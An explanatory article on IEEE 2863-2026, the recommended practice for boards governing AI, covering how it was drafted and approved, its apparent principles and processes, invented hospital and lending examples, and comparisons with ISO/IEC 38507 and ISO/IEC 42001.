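# IEEE 2863: the recommended practice for organizational governance of artificial intelligence

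## What IEEE 2863 is and how it was drafted

IEEE 2863, the *IEEE Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is a voluntary document on how organizations should govern the artificial intelligence they develop or use. Its publisher is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that produces technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). It is written mainly for the people at the top of an organization, such as a company's board of directors. In its website summary, IEEE (2026) describes principles for those people to prioritize, processes for putting the principles into effect, and case studies that apply the principles to the processes.

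The correct designation is IEEE 2863-2026, because the number ends with the year of approval and the IEEE SA Standards Board approved the document on 4 June 2026. Some references mistakenly call it "2863-2023". IEEE SA's record of the Board's decisions lists 2863-2026 as a new standard, not a revision (IEEE SA, 2026), and IEEE's page for the document shows no superseded edition. IEEE SA still listed the work as an open project in April 2026.

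### Governance and the governing body

Governance, in this field, means setting an organization's direction, overseeing how people carry it out and holding them to account. Management is the daily work of carrying it out. If a hospital is considering software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the governance questions are whether to use such software at all, how much error to tolerate, and who has to tell the board when something goes wrong. Choosing the supplier, training the nurses and checking the weekly error figures are management. In a small firm, the same person may do both jobs.

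An organization's governing body is the group of people who answer for the whole organization. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* use the same term for the association's own purposes, with a board of directors as the example and boards of regents and boards of governors as the university equivalents. The international standard ISO/IEC 38507, which also concerns the governance of AI, separates the governing body from managers in the same way. According to its abstract, which appears in StandICT.eu's *Information technology*, the guidance is first for members of the governing body, and executive managers belong to a "wider community" of other readers.

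Boards of directors are an unusual audience for IEEE. In the same round of approvals, IEEE also approved documents on letter designations for radar-frequency bands and on wireless networks worn on the body, both matters for engineers. A board of directors seldom builds or operates an AI system. It has to act through other people, so advice to a board mostly concerns what to ask for, whom to make responsible and what to do with the answers.

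### What "recommended practice" means

IEEE uses the word "standard" both for everything the Standards Board approves, including IEEE 2863, and more narrowly for documents with mandatory requirements. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* separates standards in the narrow sense from recommended practices and guides, and each of the three has a characteristic verb. The verb meanings below come from Electric Book Works' *IEEE SA Standard Template*, a copy of the template for IEEE drafts.

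| Class of document | What it contains | Typical verb | Meaning of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mandatory requirements | shall | Anyone who wants to conform has to do this, without deviation |
| Recommended practice | Procedures and positions that IEEE prefers | should | One course is preferable, but others remain open |
| Guide | Alternative approaches, with no clear-cut recommendation | may | The action is permissible within the limits of the document |

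As its title indicates, IEEE 2863 is a recommended practice. IEEE's style manual reserves that term for documents that provide recommendations, according to *“Standards” Word Usage*, a set of slides from PES PSRC, an IEEE power-engineering committee. IEEE has no power to compel anybody, so even a requirement, marked by "shall", binds only those who choose to conform. A recommendation, marked by "should", is weaker still. A board that considers a recommendation in IEEE 2863 and decides on another course has not broken a requirement.

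The bylaws state that IEEE "does not offer interpretations of its standards", so an organization that adopts IEEE 2863 has to decide for itself what a difficult passage means.

### How a draft becomes an IEEE standard

All three classes go through the same procedure. The figures here come from the current rules, and some details may have differed when the project began in 2020.

Work starts with a project authorization request (PAR), a form that sets the document's scope and deadline. A standards committee, a standing body responsible for an area of technology, files the form. A review committee called NesCom examines it, and the Standards Board decides whether to approve it. A PAR lasts four years. If the work takes longer, the standards committee must request an extension, or IEEE SA can withdraw the project administratively.

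A working group then writes the draft. Its meetings are open to all interested parties, and everyone who takes part must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for or supports their participation. IEEE SA runs these groups by one of two methods. Under the individual method, people act on their own qualifications and experience. Under the entity method, the members are organizations such as companies, agencies and universities, whose representatives may vote as instructed. If one party dominates a group, the default remedy under either method is to count its votes as one.

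The working group cannot approve its own text, so a balloting group votes on whether to approve it. The invitation to join the balloting group stays open for at least 15 days, and no one can join once voting begins. IEEE SA members can join, and others can pay a fee to take part in a single ballot. Balloters classify themselves by interest, for example as producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. The group should have at least ten members if they are individuals, or five if they are entities.

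The thresholds for the vote are in a later clause of IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*:

- At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot. The first ballot runs for 30 days or more, and an extension of up to 60 days is possible if too few have come in.
- Abstentions must stay below 30% of the ballots returned.
- At least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. A vote against the draft counts in this calculation only if the voter attaches comments.

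Suppose a balloting group has 40 members. At least 30 must return ballots for the vote to be valid. If exactly 30 do and eight of them abstain (a ninth abstention would void the ballot), 22 votes remain, and the draft can pass with approval from 17 of the 40 members. The working group still has to deal with the objections of the five who voted against it.

A comment resolution group, which is either the working group itself or a part of it, must record whether it accepted, revised or rejected the change proposed in each comment. It must also explain any decision not to accept the wording as proposed. A 60-day public review opens with the first ballot, and during it anyone may buy the draft and comment, but not vote.

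If the text then changes in substance, or if objections remain, the draft goes back to the balloters for a recirculation of at least ten days. They receive the unresolved objections word for word, with the objectors' names and the group's replies, and may change their votes. Once a draft has reached 75% approval, the comment resolution group can set aside new comments unless they concern changed passages, passages affected by the changes or points still in dispute. Otherwise, a long document could recirculate indefinitely. If the remaining objections can't be resolved in a reasonable time, the standards committee should send the draft on anyway because, according to the manual, IEEE "has an obligation to the majority" to review and publish quickly.

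The draft next goes to a second review committee, RevCom, with any unresolved objections, and then to the Standards Board, where 75% of the voting members present must vote for it. The Board's approval confirms that the committee followed the rules, that the ballot showed consensus, and that the objections were considered. Technical decisions remain with the standards committee and the groups beneath it, and the Board hears appeals only about procedure. Approval of IEEE 2863 is therefore evidence that the people who took part agreed on it, not that organizations following its advice end up with safer or fairer AI.

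Editors then prepare the text for publication. Standards are usually published three to six months after approval, according to a flyer for IEEE's draft standards subscription (IEEE, 2025).

### The project from 2020 to 2026

The Standards Board authorized the project on 13 February 2020 as P2863. The "P" marks a project that has not yet become a standard. Under the project authorization request (PAR), the document was to set out governance criteria, such as safety and transparency, and steps to put them into practice.

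The sponsor was the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee of the IEEE Computer Society, one of the technical societies within IEEE. IEEE's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020) defines the committee's remit as standards that enable "the governance and practice of artificial intelligence", with reference to machine learning, algorithms and the use of data. Most of the committee's work leans towards practice. The round of decisions that approved 2863 also covered the committee's standard on modelling three-dimensional digital humans and its modified project on labelling data for power lines. The Computer Society's page about the committee, *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee*, lists P2863 among the main projects and tags it "Policy".

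Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, chaired the working group. His academic work on "soft law", meaning expectations about conduct that governments do not directly enforce, bears on why anyone might follow a document of this kind. The other members are harder to identify because IEEE's page for the document lists only Marchant and a staff program manager, Christy Bahn. IEEE also publishes a roster of the sponsoring committee, which includes Marchant, people from Alibaba, Huawei, NVIDIA, Lockheed Martin, the City of Toronto and many universities, and others who give their affiliation as "Self". But that committee oversees many projects, so its roster does not show who worked on this one.

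It is also unclear from IEEE's public pages whether the group used the individual or the entity method. IEEE gives the sponsoring committee's working groups rules for both. The document itself should contain the answer, because the bylaws require every draft and the final text to state what type of balloting group voted on it. The list of balloters is also obtainable in principle, because IEEE SA's rules provide for its release after a standard is approved, on request through the chair of the standards committee. For a group of individuals, the list gives each person's name, affiliation and interest category, which would show how many balloters came from firms that sell AI. The public pages contain no ballot figures either, so one can infer from the approval only that the draft met the thresholds.

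From the outside, progress appears to have been slow. In July 2024, the AI Standards Hub's online catalogue entry, *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the project at the "pre-draft" stage. Draft D1, which IEEE advertised to subscribers in autumn 2025, is dated July 2025, more than five years after authorization.

By then the original PAR must have expired. The new projects that NesCom endorsed in October 2025 run to December 2029, the end of the fourth year after approval. On the same pattern, a PAR from February 2020 would have lapsed in December 2024. IEEE SA must therefore have granted an earlier extension, probably to the end of 2025, though this is an inference from the dates. The extension on record dates from October 2025, when NesCom recommended giving P2863 until 31 December 2026. IEEE SA's list of recommendations shows no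 dissenting vote.

A second draft, D2, followed in March 2026. The public evidence for it is a reseller's listing, mystandards.biz's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offers D2 in an unapproved and an approved version. The first ballot was probably on D1, followed by a short recirculation of D2 in the spring. A committee normally has to submit its draft at least 40 days before the Board meets, which for a meeting on 4 June means by 25 April. If the first ballot had been on a draft from March, the 60-day public review is unlikely to have ended in time. Approval came with almost seven months of the extension left.

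It is uncertain whether the edited final edition has been published. In August 2026, IEEE's page listed the status as "Active Standard", but the title still began with "IEEE Approved Draft". At the usual pace, the final edition would have appeared between early September and early December 2026. The reseller mystandards.biz shows a publication date of "2.9.2026", but that date was already on its page in June, so it cannot record a September release. The reseller stocked the draft, which was 77 pages long and priced at 102 US dollars before tax.

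For most purposes, the approved draft should be as useful as the final edition. IEEE's editors can correct grammar, punctuation and style, but a change of substance after the last ballot would have required another ballot. Page numbers and minor wording may still change, so anyone quoting the draft should call it the approved draft of March 2026.

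## Its principles, processes and case studies

Under IEEE 2863, the governing body starts from the principles, chooses processes to implement them, and can consult the case studies for examples. IEEE's summary recommends that the governing body "consider and prioritize" the principles but only "consider" the processes, so an organization could follow the advice without adopting every process. Prioritizing the principles implies ranking them. If a hospital board declares safety and privacy equally important, its staff don't know which to put first when a safety test requires patients' private records.

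The earlier IEEE 7000-2021 standard helps managers and engineers identify and prioritize ethical values, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). IEEE 2863 gives the board a similar task.

A survey of 130 executives by The Conference Board, a business research group, found that many companies had formal AI principles but implemented them unevenly, according to Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026). *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) represents the step from principles to practice as the neck of an hourglass. Laws, ethical guidelines and stakeholder pressure enter at the top, the organization translates them in the middle, and they emerge at the bottom as practices for individual AI systems. Information also has to travel back up so that the organization keeps an overview of the systems it runs. The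 researchers developed the model with industry partners and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. IEEE 2863 appears to address the same middle layer.

IEEE's free material consists of the summary, a list of keywords and the project's original scope and purpose. It does not define the principles or list the steps of the processes. The explanations below therefore describe general practice in AI governance, and the wording in IEEE 2863 may differ.

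### From the 2020 scope to the approved document

The 2020 scope called the principles "governance criteria" and the processes "process steps". Most of the items it listed match keywords of the approved draft.

| Item in the 2020 scope | Nearest match in the approved draft's keywords |
|---|---|
| Safety | Safety |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Responsibility | None, although "responsible" AI remains an aim in the summary |
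| Minimizing bias | Non-discrimination |
| Implementation | The processes as a whole |
| Performance auditing | Auditing |
| Training | None, although competency may include it |
| Compliance | None, although auditing may include it |

The keyword list is much longer than the scope. It adds principles such as controllability, explainability, privacy, security and environmental sustainability, and processes such as incident response, value chain management and red teaming. It also adds case studies and an explicit role for the governing body. Some of these additions may have been planned from the start, because the scope introduced its criteria with "such as". Others probably reflect changes in AI since 2020. For example, value chain management matters more to an organization that builds on another company's general-purpose model than to one that trains a small model of its own.

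According to the 2020 purpose statement, which the AI Standards Hub reproduces, the document would also describe how an organization can "contribute to and interact with" outside sources of governance, including government regulations, professional codes of conduct, recommendations from academics and non-governmental organizations, and public values. A company that comments on a draft regulation is contributing in this sense. The approved summary has no equivalent passage, and its nearest keyword is stakeholder identification and engagement. The working group may have cut the material, or IEEE may have left it out of a short summary.

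IEEE's keywords form a single list, with no labels to separate principles from processes, but their order offers a clue. After four general terms, the next 15 keywords fall into three alphabetical runs, which look like three groups of principles:

- human oversight, non-discrimination, privacy, social balance, stewardship and environmental sustainability, and well-being, which concern people and society
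- competency, effectiveness, safety and security, which concern how well a system and its operators perform
- accountability, controllability, explainability, transparency and trustworthiness, which concern whether people can understand, direct and answer for a system

The last eight keywords break the alphabetical pattern and are all activities, such as auditing, so they are presumably the processes. This sorting is an inference, and it is least certain for human oversight, which an organization could also treat as a process.

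IEEE's list of principles is broader than usual, but it includes a close counterpart to each of the common ones. Mäntymäki and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy.

### The principles

Safety means that a system does not expose people, property or the environment to unacceptable harm. Somebody has to decide what is unacceptable, because every emergency department sometimes overlooks an urgent patient, with or without software. Mäntymäki and colleagues expect an organization to decide which risks it will tolerate, since ethical deliberation rarely gives a clear answer. Safety also depends on the setting. Software that ranks adult patients well could be dangerous in a children's hospital, where a normal pulse is faster, even if the code works as its developers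 intended.

Security is protection against deliberate interference, such as an attacker altering the patient records that the software reads. Effectiveness is whether the system achieves its purpose. A triage tool that nurses ignore may do no harm, but it isn't effective. Competency most likely refers to the skills of the people who build, buy and operate AI.

Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. Transparency means disclosing that the organization uses a system, what it is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. A hospital could publish every test result for a neural network and still be unable to tell a patient why the network ranked her low. Conversely, a supplier could keep a points system secret even though it is simple enough for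 anyone to follow.

Different people also need different information. A patient may want to know that software affected her wait, while an auditor needs the version number and the error rates. Disclosing more can expose private data or help an attacker. Some explanation techniques produce a plausible account of a model's output that doesn't match how the model reached it, and a false explanation can make a nurse more confident in a wrong ranking.

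A board benefits from distinguishing responsibility, the duty to do a piece of work, from accountability, the duty to answer for the result. At a hospital, a data scientist may be responsible for testing a model and a nurse for checking its rankings, and a manager can reassign either task. If the hospital overlooks a patient and she dies, the board still has to answer for having put the model into use. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership Governance*, a toolkit for boards, advises clarifying who is accountable for oversight and decisions and what their responsibilities are.

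AI makes it harder to assign responsibility because many people contribute to one outcome. The supplier can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame the supplier's model, and both can blame the nurse who accepted the ranking. A common remedy is to name an owner in advance. Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* recommends connecting every use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence that supports its approval. The owner also needs the authority to stop the system, or they can be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

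Even IEEE has not settled on a vocabulary. In 2023 it authorized a separate recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. "Responsibility" is not among the keywords of IEEE 2863. The working group may have included it under accountability, or may simply not have listed it.

Human oversight means that people watch what an AI system does and can intervene. They need enough information to notice an error, enough time to consider it and the authority to act. A nurse who has four seconds to approve each of the system's rankings cannot meaningfully oversee it. Even with more time, people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, so they may give its rare errors little scrutiny.

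Controllability, by contrast, is a property of the system, namely whether people can stop it, correct it or return it to an earlier state. For example, a hospital's software agent that orders medical supplies is controllable if it has a reliable stop button, even if nobody oversees it by reading its orders. A clerk who reads every order but can't cancel any provides oversight without control.

A board may never see an AI system's individual outputs, so human oversight of a particular system usually falls to people much closer to it. The draft standard on human oversight in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

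Some of the remaining principles have clearer names than others. Non-discrimination requires that a system not treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, and an organization can test for this by comparing error rates between groups. Privacy concerns what personal information a system collects and reveals. Well-being is broader, and could include a tool's effect on nurses' working lives. Environmental sustainability includes the electricity and water that data centres use, which a board might otherwise see only as part of a supplier's bill. "Social balance" has no standard meaning in AI governance. It may refer to how benefits and burdens fall on different groups, but that is a guess. Trustworthiness usually summarizes the other qualities, so it is awkward to rank against them.

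### The processes

Each process turns information into a decision or a correction. The table shows the usual arrangement, which an organization would adapt to its size.

| Process | What goes in | Who usually acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle oversight | A register of AI systems, test results and monitoring data | System owners, who report to executives and the board | Decisions to approve, change or retire a system |
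| Auditing | Written criteria, records and access to the system | Internal auditors or an outside firm | Findings, with deadlines for corrections |
| Ethics oversight | Proposed uses and their likely effects | An ethics board or trained reviewers | Approval, refusal or conditions |
| Incident response | Alerts, complaints and system logs | Operations, security and legal staff | Containment, notice to the people affected and a repair |
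| Value chain management | Suppliers' documents, test results and contract terms | Purchasing, legal and technical staff | A choice of supplier and enforceable duties |
| Stakeholder identification and engagement | A list of affected groups, and their views | The project team and representatives of those groups | Changes to the system, or reasons for refusing them |
| Intellectual property assessment | The origins and licences of data, code and models | Lawyers and engineers | Permission to proceed, a new licence or limits on use |
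| Red teaming | A working system and a list of harms to look for | Testers who did not build the system | Reproducible failures, and new tests after repairs |

Life cycle oversight covers a system from the first proposal to its retirement. Mäntymäki and colleagues list tasks that include keeping a repository of AI systems with an identifier for each, controlling versions, and continually checking performance. The repository is often the weak point, because if a department buys a chatbot subscription without telling anyone, the people who would have assessed the system never see it. Approval can also become outdated when a supplier changes the model or the organization starts using the system for something else.

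An audit can only be as precise as its criteria. An auditor can check little against "the tool should be fair", but a tool can clearly fail a limit on the difference in error rates between men and women. An audit is also much less useful if the auditors rely on documents that the development team selected. Even a thorough audit covers only the version the auditors examined, which may no longer be in use.

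As an example of ethics oversight, IBM describes a central ethics board and a network of "focal points" that review the ethical risks of proposed uses of AI, with employee groups helping to inform the board's positions. Such review fails if it comes after the company has signed the contract, or if the reviewers can advise but not refuse. It is also uncertain what qualifies someone to be a reviewer. In September 2024, IEEE authorized work on the qualification of ethics reviewers, under the same committee as IEEE 2863. A related project covers how to certify organizations, using auditable procedures and feedback from after a product's release.

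Incident response starts when someone recognizes an incident, and AI failures are harder to recognize than a server crash. A triage tool that ranks one patient in a thousand too low keeps running normally, and each error looks like an isolated misjudgment. Staff on duty also need to know who may switch the tool off at night and how to work without it.

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. IEEE's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* has steps for defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. Small buyers may still have to accept a large supplier's terms, and may never learn whose model or data the supplier relies on. The value chain also includes customers, so an organization that sells AI has to think about what they will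 do with it.

Stakeholder engagement often fails because it happens too late or involves too narrow a group. A hospital that consults its patients' association after the software is running can change little, and the association may have no members who speak the local language poorly. Mäntymäki and colleagues include effects on stakeholder groups in their model and give the example of algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom a system may affect and how.

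Intellectual property assessment is the least obvious fit with the others, since none of the likely principles concerns property. In practice, the organization checks whether it may use the data, code and models in a system, who owns the output, and whether employees are giving away trade secrets in their prompts. Lawyers may be unable to answer some of these questions if a model's training data is poorly documented.

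Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail, for example by entering contradictory symptoms or coaxing a chatbot into revealing private data. It can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. Testers who share the developers' assumptions tend to miss the same problems. The findings are of little use without time and money for repairs.

All eight processes share a weakness at board level. Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that boards meet periodically and rely heavily on information others present to them. A board can still decide badly after excellent work by a red team if an executive reduces the findings to a green light on a slide.

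### Case studies and a hospital example

The case studies in IEEE 2863 concern specific applications of AI, which IEEE's public material does not name. According to the summary, they also show how to resolve tensions between principles. Mäntymäki and colleagues give the example of efficiency and respect for privacy. Cases suit this purpose better than a general ranking of principles, because the right choice usually depends on how much of one thing the organization would gain and how much of another it would give up. However, a board could mistakenly copy the outcome of a case in which those amounts differed from its own.

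This example and its figures are invented and do not come from IEEE 2863. A hospital's emergency department receives 50,000 patients a year, of whom 2,000 need urgent treatment. The board can buy one of two triage tools. A neural network ranks 5% of the urgent patients too low, or 100 a year, and nobody can reliably explain why it gave a particular patient a certain rank. A points system adds up visible signs such as pulse and age. It ranks 8% of the urgent patients too low, or 160 a year, but a nurse can follow every step. Both tools raise the same number of false alarms.

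On these figures, the board has to choose between explainability and accuracy, and accuracy here affects safety. But the comparison leaves out the nurses, who may notice a mistake more easily when they can see the reasons for it. The board therefore asks for a test in which nurses review old cases with known outcomes, using each tool in turn. They catch 10% of the neural network's misses, which leaves 90 a year. For the points system to do better, they would have to catch more than 70 of its 160 misses, or about 44%. They catch 25%, which leaves 120.

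The board ranks safety above explainability and chooses the neural network, which should mean 30 fewer overlooked patients a year. If the nurses had caught half of the points system's misses, only 80 would have remained. The more explainable tool would then also have been the safer one, and the two principles would not have conflicted.

The board still values explainability, which would have helped nurses catch errors and patients understand their wait, so it assigns processes to make up for part of the loss. Under life cycle oversight, the medical director is responsible for the tool and reports its misses every quarter, broken down by age, sex and language. Auditors from outside the department re-examine a random sample of low-ranked patients, since complaints alone would not reveal someone who went home and never came back. A red team tests the tool with incomplete records, such as those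 of a patient who can't speak.

The ethics committee reviews the plan before the hospital signs anything, and can require changes. Under value chain management, the contract obliges the supplier to announce each update so that the hospital can test it first. The lawyers settle whether the supplier may train its next product on the hospital's records. Patients' representatives help write the notice about the tool, and if a patient asks about a long wait, a clinician explains their condition to them. For incident response, the senior nurse on each shift may switch the tool off without asking permission, and the staff regularly practise ranking patients by hand.

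Finally, the board records when it would reconsider its choice. The points system would have missed about 30 patients a quarter, compared with 22 or 23 for the neural network. A single bad month could be chance, but if estimated misses exceed 30 in a quarter, the medical director must bring the choice back to the board.

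## How it compares with ISO/IEC 38507 and ISO/IEC 42001

Boards had international guidance on AI before IEEE 2863. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 38507, which provides guidance for governing bodies. In 2023, they published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI.

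Both documents come from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating bodies, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft international standard generally passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating bodies are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A bank or a software company therefore has no vote, although its employees can help draft the standard as experts. In an IEEE ballot, the voters are individuals or organizations.

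### ISO/IEC 38507: guidance for governing bodies

SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 38507 in a joint working group with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT service management and IT governance. JTC 1 confirmed the group in November 2018, and the group disbanded in April 2022, the month the standard was published.

The guidance builds on ISO/IEC 38500, a general standard for IT governance. Under that standard, a governing body evaluates how the organization uses IT, directs that use through plans and policies, and monitors the results. ISO (2022) adapts these three tasks to AI by asking the governing body to review its practices in four areas: direction, oversight, evaluation and reporting. Reporting means showing stakeholders that the people accountable for AI are governing it effectively.

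The advice centres on accountability. The governing body is accountable for everything the organization does, including decisions made through AI, and can't delegate that accountability. It also shouldn't attribute responsibility to the AI system itself. Members of the governing body can face penalties or removal from office if problems arise because they took too little care. Management, however, should choose particular AI systems, within guidance from the governing body.

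The case for separate advice on AI rests on three features that distinguish it from other IT. AI can automate decisions, it relies on patterns in data instead of rules that a person wrote, and it can adapt in ways nobody programmed. Controls designed for human staff may therefore fail. One example in the text is the instruction to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", which a colleague would understand but an AI system might not execute correctly. A current language model would probably cope with that instruction, but adaptation is still a problem. A system that retrains itself can give a different answer to the same input next month, so an earlier approval is a less reliable guide to its behavior.

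To keep up, a governing body can improve its members' AI skills, review the organization's use of AI more often, and set up subcommittees for risk, audit or ethics. It should pay particular attention to whether a system only presents options or also acts on them without a human. The advice on policies covers oversight, decision-making, data use, culture and values, compliance, and risk.

ISO/IEC 38507 consists mostly of recommendations, although ISO calls it an international standard. IEEE reserves the word "standard" for documents that set requirements, but ISO does not. ISO's catalogue lists a first edition and no revision (ISO, 2022). ISO/IEC 38500 has a 2024 edition, but ISO/IEC 38507 cites the 2015 edition by date, so that edition still applies.

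### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for a management system

A management system, in this sense, is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organization pursues its objectives. ISO (2023) uses the same clause structure for AI as for quality and information security, so a company that already has a management system for either can extend it. The requirements are in seven clauses:

- **Context (clause 4):** the organization determines its role towards its AI systems, such as developer or customer, whose requirements it must consider, and which of its activities the management system covers.
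- **Leadership (clause 5):** top management establishes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides resources.
- **Planning (clause 6):** the organization decides how it will assess and treat risks, assess impacts and set objectives.
- **Support (clause 7):** it provides competent people, communication and controlled documents.
- **Operation (clause 8):** it carries out the assessments and risk treatment it has planned.
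- **Performance evaluation (clause 9):** it monitors results, audits itself and holds management reviews.
- **Improvement (clause 10):** it corrects failures to meet requirements and removes their causes.

The planning clause contains most of what is specific to AI. The organization first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the organization, individuals and societies, compares the result with the criteria, and decides which risks to treat first. The method has to be consistent enough that repeated assessments are comparable.

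A separate impact assessment covers how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse affect individuals, groups and societies, with a focus on people the management system doesn't usually consider. Assessing these effects separately matters because a lender might lose little profit by refusing some reliable borrowers, while each of them loses the chance to buy a home.

To treat a risk, the organization chooses controls, which are measures that change or maintain the risk. It must check them against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has not omitted any necessary controls. Mohandas, in a blog post for Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. They range from data and life cycle management to relations with third parties.

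An organization can exclude any control on the list that it does not need. It writes a statement of applicability, which records the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a firm that buys all its models might exclude a control on model design. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

Each organization sets its own risk criteria, so the same document can serve a hospital and a software company. This also limits what conformity means, since two lenders could both conform while tolerating very different error rates.

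ISO/IEC 42001 gives the governing body a small role. It defines the term but assigns leadership duties to top management, the people who direct and control the organization at the highest level. Its notes refer readers to ISO/IEC 38507 for advice on AI policies and on how much risk to accept.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

An organization can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. To get certified, it hires a certification body, which reviews the application, decides how much time and expertise the audit needs, and sends a team. The initial audit has two stages. In management system audits, the first stage generally checks documents and readiness, and the second checks whether the system works in practice. Someone at the certification body then reviews the audit report before the body decides whether to certify the organization. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance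 audits every year, according to an anonymous reference page, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. Its auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions. If a client withholds source code or data that the auditors need, the audit can't go ahead.

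Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. One year is little experience for judging a complicated model, but the team as a whole must have the expertise to cover the client's systems. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the relevant part of the management system. Experienced AI auditors were scarce when the rules appeared, so during a transition period of up to two years after 2025, team leaders can substitute experience of information security audits for some of the required AI audit experience. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders know security better than AI.

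The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and must state that it does not authorize the labelling of products. A buyer should read both the statement of applicability and the certificate's scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 for four services (Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe) and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certification and audit are evidence about how AWS manages those services, not about the accuracy of any model a customer runs on them. Products can be certified under a different scheme, to which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can contribute, as ISO (2025) explains.

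Announcements like this one are the main public sign of uptake, because no worldwide count of certificates seems to be available. Adoption by standards bodies is more visible. On 13 March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved the ISO (2023) text as a European standard without modification, and its members had until September to make it a national standard. The 2023 edition is still current, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists guidance on implementing it among SC 42's projects.

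### The three documents side by side

The entries for IEEE 2863 rest on IEEE's public summary, so the full text may contain more.

| | IEEE 2863 | ISO/IEC 38507 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main addressee | The governing body | The governing body, then managers, advisers, policymakers and auditors | The organization, with leadership duties for top management |
| Force of wording | Recommendations ("should") | Mostly recommendations | Requirements ("shall"), with some guidance |
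| Structure | Principles, processes and case studies | Implications of AI, an overview of the technology, and policies | Seven clauses of requirements, and annexes with controls and guidance |
| Developers and users of AI | Both | Both, because "use of AI" includes developing it | Both, and providers |
| Conflicting values | The board prioritizes principles, and case studies show how to resolve tensions | The board weighs benefits against risks, in line with the organization's values | The organization sets risk criteria, and managers accept the remaining risk |
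| Evidence produced | Not specified in the summary | Reports to stakeholders | Policy, assessments, statement of applicability and audit records |
| Certification | No known scheme | None, because it is guidance | Yes, by an outside body |
| Who drafts and votes | An IEEE working group drafts, and a balloting group votes | Experts from SC 40 and SC 42 draft, and national bodies vote | Experts from SC 42 draft, and national bodies vote |

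### A lender's scoring model

A fictional lender uses a supplier's model to decide on loan applications. Each year, 36,000 of its applicants would repay a loan, and 4,000 of them are recent immigrants. The supplier releases an update that is more accurate for most applicants but less accurate for recent immigrants, perhaps because its training data contained few short credit histories.

| Reliable applicants wrongly refused per year | Old version | Update |
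|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants (4,000) | 400 (10%) | 800 (20%) |
| Everyone else (32,000) | 3,200 (10%) | 2,560 (8%) |
| Total (36,000) | 3,600 (10%) | 3,360 (9.3%) |

The supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement, because the total falls by 240. A manager who sees only the overall error rate would install the update.

The managers have the most to do under ISO/IEC 42001. Before installing the update, they repeat the risk and impact assessments and test both versions on old loans with known outcomes. The results are estimates because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the lender's risk criteria allow a gap of at most five percentage points between groups, and the update produces a gap of 12. The managers then keep the old version and report the problem to the supplier.

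If the update had installed itself overnight, the managers would restore the old version and remove the cause, for instance by switching off automatic updates. They might also find that their statement of applicability wrongly excluded a control on suppliers. IEEE 2863's processes include value chain management and incident response, so managers following it would probably take similar steps, and might also reconsider the applications of immigrants the lender had already refused.

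Under ISO/IEC 38507, the board can't blame the supplier or the model. It leaves the choice of version to the managers, but asks how they discovered the problem, whether the board's policies cover supplier updates, and whether five points is still the right limit. It must also be able to show stakeholders that its oversight works.

IEEE 2863 would have the board consider which principles take priority. The managers propose a compromise: the old version for recent immigrants and the update for everyone else. This would produce 2,960 wrongful refusals, the fewest of any option, and a gap of two points. But the lender would be treating applicants differently because they are immigrants, which may be unlawful and which some board members consider discriminatory in itself. Even if the board ranks non-discrimination first, it still has to decide whether that means equal treatment or similar error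 rates. A case study that worked through such a choice could help.

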